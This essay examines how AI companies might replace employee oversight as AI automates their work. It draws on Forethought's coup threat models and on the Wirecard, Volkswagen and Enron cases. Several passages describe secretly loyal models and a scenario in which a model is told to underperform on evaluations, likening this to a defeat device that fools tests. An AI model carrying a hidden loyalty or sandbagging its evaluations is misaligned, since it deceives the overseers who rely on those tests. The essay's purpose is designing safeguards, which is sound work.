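# Institutional Substitutes for Staff Oversight at Highly Automated AI Developers

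## What employees check at an AI company, and what automation removes

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their executives control the budget, staff and computers, but until recently could do little without the researchers, engineers and security staff who carried out the work. These employees saw most of what the company did and could refuse to take part, object, leave or report it. Staff oversight is the check on executives that arises from this dependence.

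That check weakens as AI systems take over the work. At a highly automated AI developer, AI systems would do most of the research, engineering and operations, and few humans would see the details. Researchers, lawmakers and some of the companies have proposed institutional substitutes, including records that expose later tampering and board seats for employees. The main question for each is whether it would withstand leaders who wanted to remove it.

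Employees limit their leaders by noticing, refusing, leaving and telling others. The last three depend on noticing. An engineer who reads a colleague's code, or wonders why a training run uses unannounced data, learns things that rarely appear in board papers. An employee who refuses an order delays it, and the leader has to look for someone else, who then also knows about it. Employees who leave take skills that the company cannot quickly replace, and a cluster of departures alerts outsiders even when nobody explains it. Employees can also bypass the leader and tell colleagues, directors, regulators, courts or journalists what they know. What they say need not concern wrongdoing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated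 AI development.

Employees are not a dependable check on their company. They own shares, admire founders and can all make the same mistake. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed.

### One order, before and after automation

Suppose a chief executive wants the company's next model to secretly favour the executive's interests while appearing to follow its published rules of behaviour. The change would be made during post-training, the late stage of training that gives a model its character and goals. Somebody has to write the altered training examples and launch the training run, and a second engineer usually approves the code. The people who test models for hidden behaviour must join the plan or fail to detect the change. Security staff control the permissions and logs. Other colleagues who don't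 know about the plan can also open the training records or examine the model with internal tools.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, the Forethought researcher said he thought the ideal coalition for giving a model a secret loyalty would include both the team that instils the loyalty and the team that tests for it. The first team could do it alone if it had access to the testers' code, because it could then train the model to pass their tests.

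Suppose, as a rough illustration, that five people know of the plan today and forty more could expose it in the course of ordinary work. Once AI systems write the data, run the training and keep the records, the executive gives an instruction and perhaps needs two administrators to grant access. If each person has an independent 5% chance of objecting or reporting, the chance that nobody does is 0.95 raised to the number of people, or about 10% for forty-five people and about 90% for two. Real employees do not act independently. A leader approaches the loyal ones first, and most people take their cue from their colleagues, so the chance of silence in a large staff is higher than 10%. It would still have to rise a very long way to reach 90%.

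### The argument about loyal AI workforces

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the wider danger. It starts from the premise that even dictators rely on other people. They need soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has limited rulers throughout history. Sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence, because a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person.

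They do not expect such loyalty by default. They expect pressure on developers to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in government and the military. But they worry that leaders have the motive and authority to push for the opposite, that a crisis would reduce scrutiny, and that nobody knows exactly how to specify correct behaviour when laws, instructions and morality conflict.

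In one Forethought scenario, an AI company builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore follow unethical instructions if they are legal, which could include building a hidden loyalty to the chief executive into the next generation of models. Each generation helps train the next, and eventually governments and armed forces buy systems with the same loyalty. The company's leaders might also keep the strongest models for themselves. Forethought adds that they could tell a secretly loyal model to underperform on evaluations, so that outsiders would not know how capable it was.

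The argument rests on strong assumptions. The AI must surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and the systems of April 2025 were far from doing so. Openly or secretly loyal systems lead to a coup mainly if governments and militaries deploy them. Auditors must also miss any secret loyalty, which they may do if their AI is weaker than the company's or they have too little access to its training data.

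Forethought holds that the danger is greatest with a single leading company but exists with several. A leader might attempt a coup with a system that only seemed loyal, so the argument does not require success at alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. The part of the argument about a company's internal checks assumes much less than the part about a coup. It requires only AI that can do the work of the engineers whom an executive would otherwise have had to ask, not robot soldiers.

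In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, gives its team's guesses for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. The guesses range from 2% to 20%, assuming the world avoids a takeover by AI itself, and would be higher if the team also counted small groups. Someone who accepts 10% and thinks the world has an even chance of avoiding AI takeover would therefore put the overall probability at 5%. The tenfold spread within one team suggests that the figures reflect the team's level of concern more than a measurement.

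### The case against

Davidson raises some of the best objections. A head of state can openly demand obedient AI and claim a legitimate reason, whereas a company has to hide what it has done for a long time. He told Filan that someone might invent a new test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Plotters may not be able to delete every record of the training data, and employees and outside users probe models in unpredictable ways. He thought that through most of a period of very rapid AI progress, a company might conclude that it would probably get caught.

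Military AI would also be hard for one company to control, because the armed forces would run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, contractors would review the designs, and military security staff already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson said he did not know whether one company's model could build all those systems so that they stayed under the company's control.

An executive who wants an AI to be secretly loyal to him also has reason to fear it. Filan argued that anyone who succeeds in making a model hide its goals should wonder whether it is hiding others, and that even a one-in-twenty chance of this is a risk not worth taking for somebody with a comfortable life. Davidson was not persuaded, because the developer might have better tests than any outsider and might already have accepted a similar risk by deploying the model. He granted, though, that a company worried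 about misalignment would hesitate to push its AI into the military quickly. The AI Futures Project similarly points out that an AI loyal to an executive looks the same from the outside as one that is exploiting him. This risk deters cautious people, but the leaders who most need deterring may not be cautious.

AI systems could preserve part of the check that employees provide if developers train them to put the law above their leaders' instructions and to reject any request to insert a hidden loyalty. They might refuse more consistently than people who fear for their jobs. A company could also assign AI systems to audit its work and report problems. But a system trained to refuse unlawful orders could still carry out harmful orders that are lawful, and the people who train it decide what it will refuse. Employees at AI companies have also had access to "helpful-only" models, which have few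 safety guardrails. The blog Planned Obsolescence therefore proposes requiring companies to train models to obey the law, placing internal controls on the chief executive, and having a third party verify both. Without that verification, outsiders would have to trust the company's claim that its internal models would refuse any orders at all.

Courts, investors, customers and rivals would all remain as checks on the company. A judge can order it to produce documents or halt a transaction. Investors can withhold money for the next data centre, and customers can move to a competitor. Rivals may be the most important check as long as they stay close. Planned Obsolescence describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as having been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. The AI Futures Project accepts that a single group would find it harder to act against government and society if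 several teams kept pace. It also believes that a suitably concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be much easier than preventing misalignment.

Outsiders such as judges, investors and customers may act too slowly. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger lead in capability than it does now. These outsiders also rely on employees, who are the original source of much of what they know about misconduct inside a company.

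### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Automation may also stop before any of this applies. When each researcher produces more, hiring more researchers can become worthwhile, and the last tasks left to people may be those where they exercise the most judgement. The companies' own figures show that automation is advancing quickly and that people still do a good deal of the work.

Claude models wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Writing code is only part of research, and in September Campbell (2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, according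 to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If this trend ran to its end, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

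A follow-up in November gave success rates for OpenAI's coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the estimates:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

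Agents completed 79% of tasks without human intervention when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. This is awkward for staff oversight, since monitoring a training run is one of the places where a person might notice something odd. Scale makes noticing harder still, because nobody reads everything the agents produce. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing in a day on coding agents.

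By these measures, neither company was a highly automated AI developer in late 2026, and an executive who wanted to alter a model secretly would still have needed human help. But the measures have weaknesses. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and propose also tracking measures such as capital's share of research spending and whether oversight keeps up. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power.

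### Leaders who resist, and how to test a substitute

Much of this automation happens through internal deployment, in which a company uses its own AI model, often before or without releasing it publicly. Customers and outside testers may never use the model that does the company's research. In April 2025, Forethought noted that companies used models internally for months before releasing them and were not required to disclose what those models could do. As one remedy, Planned Obsolescence suggests requiring companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use themselves.

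A substitute for staff oversight has to work on careless, evasive and defiant leaders. Careless leaders neglect a check, for example by failing to repair a logging system that breaks during a busy week. Evasive leaders secretly get around it, for example by leaving the logs running but moving sensitive work to machines that the logs do not cover. Defiant leaders openly refuse it and wait to see whether anyone will force them to comply. Evasive and defiant leaders both count as determined leadership, which means executives who lawfully control a company's budget, staff and systems and actively try to escape a check. A reminder may be enough for careless leaders. Evasive leaders require evidence from a source they do not control, and defiant leaders require someone with the power to compel them.

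The main proposals are these:

- Tamper-evident logs would record what AI systems do inside a company in a form that exposes later changes or deletions.
- Accounting for computing power would compare the capacity that a company owns or rents with the work it has recorded, so that hidden activity leaves a gap.
- Laws on regulators' access would oblige developers to report on their internal use of AI or to open it to inspection.
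- Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with access like an employee's to a developer's systems, documents and staff.
- Minimum human staffing would keep a fixed number of qualified people in positions where they can see the work and stop it.
- Employee board seats would give staff a legal right to elect some of the company's directors.
- Whistleblower protection would shield people who report misconduct from retaliation.

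Four questions help compare substitutes for staff oversight. The first is who produces the evidence, because if it comes from systems that the executives control, an evasive leader can shape it before anyone else sees it. The second is whether the company can withdraw the check. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, and has more confidence in those that no company can cancel alone, such as government oversight. The third is whether people outside would notice if the check disappeared. A missing report is obvious if the law sets a deadline for it, whereas a company can stop a voluntary disclosure without missing any deadline. The fourth is whether anyone outside can act in time, since court cases take months and Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

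Staff oversight works fairly well as long as the company needs its staff. Employees gather evidence by doing their jobs. Leaders can dismiss any one of them but not all of them, and a mass departure is hard to hide. An engineer who declines to launch a training run delays it that same day, before any outsider has heard of it. An inspector or judge who learns of the run afterwards has to undo what has already been done.

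## Wirecard and Volkswagen: how executives deceived auditors and regulators

Auditors and regulators have always had to judge companies from the outside, and some executives have deceived them for years. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in cash that probably never existed. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed emissions tests only because their software recognised the test. Both companies deceived overseers who relied on evidence that the company could influence.

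Company-supplied evidence passes through the company, or someone it pays, before an overseer sees it, as when the finance department forwards a bank statement to the auditor. Independently obtained evidence comes from a source the company does not control, as when the bank sends a letter directly to the auditor. Both documents may show the same balance, but one person in the finance department can forge the statement, while a false letter requires an accomplice at the bank.

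### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard handled card payments for merchants and belonged to the DAX 30, an index of Germany's largest listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from what it called third-party acquiring. Where it lacked a licence, it said, partner companies in Asia processed the payments and owed it a commission. Wirecard said that a trustee held these commissions as security in escrow accounts, separate from its ordinary bank accounts. An auditor therefore had to verify both the business and the cash through outside firms that Wirecard had picked.

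Wirecard's auditor was EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, a special investigator for the German parliament later found that EY seemed to have checked the revenue only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee. Inconsistencies in those documents could have alerted EY to problems.

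An auditor could compare what a partner said it owed with what the trustee said it held. The two confirmations looked like separate sources, but anyone who controlled both the partner and the trustee could make the figures agree, so a match proved very little.

EY could have asked the banks to report the escrow account balances to it directly, as auditors routinely do. International auditing standards require auditors to keep control of such requests so that the client cannot interfere. EY instead accepted documents that came through the trustee. According to BNN Bloomberg, the special investigator also noted that EY approved the 2016 accounts although its own audit had raised some 20 issues, several of which substantially affected the figures.

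EY argues that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. Good forgeries can fool a careful reader, and an auditor lacks a detective's powers. But the defence is weakest on the cash, the item that eventually brought Wirecard down, because an auditor can check a balance by writing to the bank, without having to spot a forgery.

### How the German regulators responded

Germany divided the supervision of company accounts between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined the accounts first. BaFin, the state financial regulator, could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about the panel's work. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, examines how both bodies handled Wirecard.

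FREP selected Wirecard's 2014 accounts for examination through its system of sampling and rotation. During the examination, whistleblowers and journalists made allegations about the company, which ESMA thought FREP should have pursued more thoroughly and with more scepticism. FREP did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017, despite further reports in the international press, and BaFin did not ask it to do so during that period.

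In early 2019 the Financial Times published detailed allegations of accounting fraud at Wirecard. BaFin responded in February by banning new short sales of the shares for two months. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they have a reason to look for fraud. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against Financial Times journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the journalists. According to Insurance Journal's (2021) account of the parliamentary inquiry, the ban lent credence to Wirecard's story that speculators were manipulating its share price.

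BaFin also asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. At the beginning of 2019, the press questioned whether Wirecard's partner business existed, but the two bodies did not extend the examination to that business until October.

ESMA found that BaFin and FREP had adequate resources and highly skilled staff. Their problems were in obtaining evidence and sharing information. The law required both bodies to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but they thought this required strong evidence, and ESMA doubted that they had the power to get such evidence from auditors and other third parties. Confidentiality rules kept them from sharing some of what they knew with each other. Inside BaFin, the team responsible for company accounts missed relevant press articles, even ones that had sharply lowered Wirecard's share price. A government that hires excellent engineers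 to inspect AI companies could repeat this failure if the engineers have to rely on those companies for every document.

ESMA also raised doubts about BaFin's independence. Some members of BaFin's market-abuse team traded securities linked to Wirecard, and BaFin did not know what shares its employees held. BaFin also reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting, but ESMA saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's decisions.

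The parliamentary inquiry heard about 100 witnesses. Bloomberg Law's *German ‘Siege Mentality’ Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* (2021) reported that opposition parties concluded the authorities had systematically failed despite early signs of wrongdoing. The inquiry's 4,500-page final report put the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, under pressure three months before a general election, according to DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021). A lawmaker from his own party defended him and said EY could and should have noticed the fraud. Party interest explains some of this disagreement over who deserved most blame, but members of several parties criticized EY.

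### Collapse, sanctions and trial

Wirecard's supervisory board hired another large accounting firm, KPMG, in October 2019 to investigate the allegations. KPMG did not find a fraud, but it reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. It had not received the underlying transaction data from the partners. It had much the same sort of material that EY had accepted, but it did not regard the papers on the escrow accounts as sufficient proof.

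EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade and was auditing those for 2019 when two banks in the Philippines, which supposedly held the €1.9 billion, said that the documents in their names were false. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that it might have given EY false confirmations. Four days later its board said that the money probably did not exist, and the company filed for insolvency within the week.

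Germany's audit watchdog filed a criminal complaint against EY. In 2023 it fined the firm €500,000, fined five individual auditors, and barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest businesses. The firm's fine was less than 1/3,000 of the missing cash, so the ban on new audits was the heavier penalty. Germany has since abolished the two-stage system and given BaFin sole responsibility, with stronger powers to investigate.

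The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, began in Munich in December 2022 and was still running in December 2026. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* warns the date could slip. Prosecutors put the damage at €3 billion. Braun has spent almost six and a half years in custody. He says he knew nothing and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who vanished in 2020, diverted real money. The judges called this account baseless in September, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Of the two other defendants, the former head of the Dubai business has largely confirmed the charges and the former chief accountant denies taking part.

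The court has therefore not yet ruled on who was responsible, six years after it became clear that the accounts were wrong. In a separate civil case, the same court had already declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they greatly overstated the company's assets. BTW Media notes that the court could do this without deciding whether anybody had forged particular bank confirmations or whether the partner business was wholly invented.

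### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States, and its agreed statement of facts with the Department of Justice describes the fraud. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that the car could not both meet the new US limit on nitrogen oxide emissions and attract enough buyers, so they told engineers to write software to cheat the test.

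The official test runs a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. When Volkswagen's software detected that sequence, it ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. US law calls such software a defeat device.

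Volkswagen needed certificates from the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) before it could sell the cars. It submitted its own test results with its applications. It also had to describe and justify every device that altered the emission controls, but it left out the software that weakened those controls outside the test. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the omission, because the cars would have passed again.

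Some staff noticed and objected. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function, which they had borrowed from Audi, was pure cheating and could not go into the American cars. That autumn, lower-level engineers took their objections to the supervisor in charge of engine development, with the support of their immediate superiors. The supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. A heated meeting in October 2007 also ended with permission to continue. The scheme went on even though employees elected half of the company's supervisory board, and no employee revealed it to US regulators until August 2015.

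Automation had not yet weakened staff oversight at Volkswagen. The company needed its engineers to carry out the scheme, and they understood it and objected. But the managers who heard their objections had already decided to go ahead, and the engineers built the software after being overruled.

In 2012 some Volkswagen cars began to suffer hardware failures. Engineers suspected that the emissions-cheating software had left the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors using a document, which both supervisors told them to destroy. The engineers then refined the software so that cars started in road mode and checked whether the steering wheel was being turned, since drivers do not turn it during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during routine maintenance and told regulators and customers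 that the update improved the vehicles.

### Eighteen months of false explanations

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the on-road emissions of three European diesels: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* describes the results as puzzling. Both Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, and the worst readings were around 40 times the legal limit.

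DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the high readings came from cars with either of two exhaust-cleaning systems. This made a fault in one component a less likely explanation. But the measurements could not show what caused the high readings, and Volkswagen exploited this for 18 months.

Volkswagen's engineers formed a task force in spring 2014 to answer the regulators' questions. Senior supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April the task force gave one of these supervisors an estimate of what discovery could cost, including a fine for each car. In October employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the readings. The company also offered repairs, which suggested that it was working on the problem. CARB asked increasingly specific questions and ran further tests of its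 own.

The regulators then threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models, which would have stopped Volkswagen from selling them. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script to continue the concealment at a meeting with CARB. The next day an employee disregarded the script and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and EPA issued a public notice of violation on 18 September. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published the same day, credits the university's measurements with starting the investigation.

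Meanwhile, Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, won approval for a second set of engines on its word alone. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 cars with larger, three-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees said on 24 March that they did not, and CARB approved the cars the following day, even though it had spent almost a year questioning the company about suspicious emissions. The engines did contain a defeat device. On 2 November EPA issued a notice covering these engines too. Volkswagen denied the charge that day, but Audi conceded it on 19 November.

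The two notices led to cases that covered about 590,000 cars in the United States. US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists the main American settlements:

| Settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cars with two-litre engines and the harm they caused, June 2016 | $14.7 billion |
| Cars with three-litre engines and the harm they caused, December 2016 | $1 billion |
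| Criminal penalty, January 2017 | $2.8 billion |
| Civil environmental, customs and financial claims, January 2017 | $1.5 billion |

These add up to $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car. Volkswagen also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor, and a grand jury indicted six executives and employees. One settlement requires the company to road-test its cars with the type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

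Shortly before the admission, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. A company lawyer had told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check their files, which several of them took as advice to delete. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. The lawyer also advised employees to keep new data on USB drives and to save only final versions to the company's system, and then only if necessary. This practice is harder to guard against than deletion, because a log of deletions does not show files that were never saved to the system.

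### Why outside evidence worked

A company can pass a check that relies on its own evidence by deceiving only at the point being checked. Wirecard needed documents that agreed with each other to support its false accounts. Volkswagen needed cars that met emissions limits during a test whose sequence of speeds was known in advance. More checks of the same kind added reassurance without adding information, because the same people could prepare for all of them.

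Volkswagen's software would have fooled even a government laboratory with its own staff and equipment, so independence from the company was not enough. The road measurements succeeded because the company had not prepared the cars for them. Telling a secretly loyal AI model to underperform on evaluations, as executives do in one of the scenarios described earlier, would work like the defeat device. An evaluator who uses a published test, or one that company staff can read in advance, could be fooled in the same way as the laboratory. Observing the model during its ordinary work would be closer to measuring a car's emissions on the road.

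Anybody can buy or rent a Volkswagen, and the Philippine banks had no reason to protect Wirecard, but outside researchers would need an AI developer's permission or a legal right to test a model that it uses only internally. An overseer might instead look for traces that the model leaves with other firms, such as the developer's suppliers.

The two cases are also a reason not to rely on outside evidence alone. Road tests showed that something was wrong with Volkswagen's cars, but confirming the explanation took an employee's disclosure, and finding out who had known took internal emails. The regulators' threat to withhold certificates also mattered, because West Virginia University had the measurements in 2014 but could not make Volkswagen answer. Wirecard similarly survived years of critical journalism until its auditor refused to approve the accounts.

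### How much fraud stays hidden

Famous frauds are a biased sample. Their exposure was often dramatic because ordinary checks had failed first. An auditor who finds a false invoice and has the client correct it does not make the news. A list of scandals therefore makes audits look worse than they are, and it also leaves out frauds that nobody has discovered.

One way to reduce this bias is to study every known case instead of only the famous ones. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators detected many of the frauds, and that detection did not depend mainly on investors, auditors or the US securities regulator (SEC). Potential whistleblowers were significantly more likely to come forward if they had access to information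 or could earn a financial reward. This fits both the engineers at Volkswagen and the journalists at the Financial Times, but the study still covers only frauds that became public.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave economists a way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large listed US companies until the scandal at its client Enron, an energy company, destroyed it. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers began to examine these companies closely. The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that had started before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

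The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Eight measures from 1998 to 2000 gave no sign that Andersen's clients had been more fraudulent. If both assumptions hold, the rate of fraud exposed at Andersen's former clients is the true rate, and dividing the rate exposed at other companies by it gives the share of frauds that normal scrutiny catches. For instance, if fraud were exposed at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, normal scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three.

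| Measure of misconduct | Large US companies caught, yearly average | Estimated share that normal scrutiny catches |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors detected | about 1% | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 13.5% | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 3.4% | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 2.6% | 52% |

The economists' preferred estimate, which combines the two measures on which auditors should do best, is that 33% of frauds are caught, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Applying that rate to the class-action cases implies that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

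Some frauds at Andersen's former clients probably stayed hidden even under the extra scrutiny, which would put the true share caught below 33%. The true share could also be higher, because nervous new auditors may have corrected borderline accounts that they would normally have let stand, and lawyers may have sued more readily. Both would make the amount of hidden fraud look larger than it was. Most of the class actions ended in settlements, so no court established that anybody had intended to deceive. The auditor-detected measure rests on only 21 cases. In 2004 to 2006, when the scrutiny had faded, there was no significant difference between the same groups of companies, which supports the view that Andersen's clients were not unusual.

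The Andersen episode is also evidence in favour of auditors, because new ones with a strong reason to be suspicious helped find problems that had got through earlier audits. The estimate cannot include the fraud that audits prevent, since a finance director who expects the auditor to write to the bank has less reason to invent a deposit. Even modest prevention could justify considerable expense. The economists put the cost of corporate fraud in the United States at $254 billion in 2004, against about $20 billion a year for complying with the accounting law that Congress passed after Enron. By their calculation, the law would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies that start a fraud by one percentage point.

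## Enron and OpenAI: how boards lost control of executives

Unlike auditors or engineers, a company's directors can dismiss its chief executive. But most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they supervise. Enron's directors approved a conflict of interest. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, and he returned five days later.

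### What Enron's board approved

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its code of conduct barred employees from profiting from businesses that dealt with Enron, unless the chief executive made an exception. In 1999 and 2000 the board approved three exceptions for Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer. These let him set up and run investment partnerships, called LJM, that bought assets from Enron. He could therefore profit from deals in which he was supposed to protect Enron's interests. Enron's management wanted the partnerships because they moved debt and weak assets off the company's books.

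The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) describes how little time the directors spent on the partnerships. They received the first proposal by fax three days before an hour-long telephone meeting in June 1999, which also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. In October the finance committee approved the second partnership at a 90-minute meeting. One director was later sent that partnership's sales brochure and threw it away unread. The brochure listed two more Enron finance officers as principals, and neither had an exemption from the code.

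A partner at Andersen, Enron's auditor, had asked in an email why any director in his or her right mind would approve such a scheme. The head of the Enron audit replied that he agreed it was a bad idea and had made the board's approval a condition of accepting it. Andersen was relying on the board to object, but several directors believed that Andersen would protect Enron by reviewing the deals.

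The board required two senior officers to approve every deal with the partnerships and its audit committee to review the deals once a year. For the first review, the committee received one sheet of paper listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on it. The board's own inquiry, led by William Powers, found that there had been ten deals; *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reprints its findings on oversight. No committee member asked to see the approval forms. Some forms lacked the required signatures, and the compliance boxes were already ticked in print. In at least 13 deals, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow.

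Checking Fastow's pay would have been the simplest test of whether the partnerships were fair to Enron, because large profits for him would have suggested bad terms for the company. In October 2000 the finance committee asked for a review of what he earned from them. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all top executives, without naming Fastow because he did not want to start gossip. He never got the figures and let the matter drop. A year later, after The Wall Street Journal had reported on the partnerships, he and another director called Fastow, who admitted to receiving $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

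### Whether the directors were deceived

All 13 Enron directors the Senate's staff interviewed denied that the board had failed. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, called a director's work a part-time job and said nobody could blame directors for problems others had concealed from them.

Enron's directors had a case that others had withheld information from them. Fastow told the finance committee in May 2000 that one partnership expected a return of about 18% a year, but in October he told the partnership's investors 51%. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss their worries about the partnerships. Two of them attended a meeting of Enron's audit committee a week later and apparently spoke with the committee without management present, but the Powers Report found no evidence that they mentioned those worries. Powers and Raymond Troubh concluded that the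 board could not be faulted for failing to act on information that others withheld. Winokur, the third member of their inquiry, took no part in judging the board.

But the directors knew about the conflict of interest. They also knew that a partnership had generated more than $2 billion of cash flow for Enron in six months, and that Fastow said he was spending three hours a week on it, but none of them asked how this was possible. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that what they knew should have made them demand more. The pay review supports this conclusion, because any director willing to embarrass an executive could have carried it out without accounting skills.

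The directors also had little contact with the staff. They routinely dealt with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not normally meet without management. In March 2000 Enron's treasurer, Jeff McMahon, complained about Fastow to the company's president, Jeffrey Skilling. According to McMahon's notes, Fastow was both his boss and his opponent in negotiations, and was pressing him to accept deals that were bad for shareholders. The inquiry found no sign that Skilling acted on the complaint. McMahon soon accepted a transfer, and neither he nor Skilling told the board. Enron had no employee-elected directors, who might have heard about the complaint from a colleague.

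### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making business in 2019. The nonprofit's board governed both. By late 2023 most of the directors were independent of the company and, according to OpenAI (2023), held no shares in it. They could remove the chief executive without asking any investor. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, although its 2019 agreement gave it an effective veto over mergers and changes to the company's structure.

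OpenAI's directors had strong legal powers but much weaker information about what the company was doing. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to court records that GeekWire examined. The records come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents to support his case.

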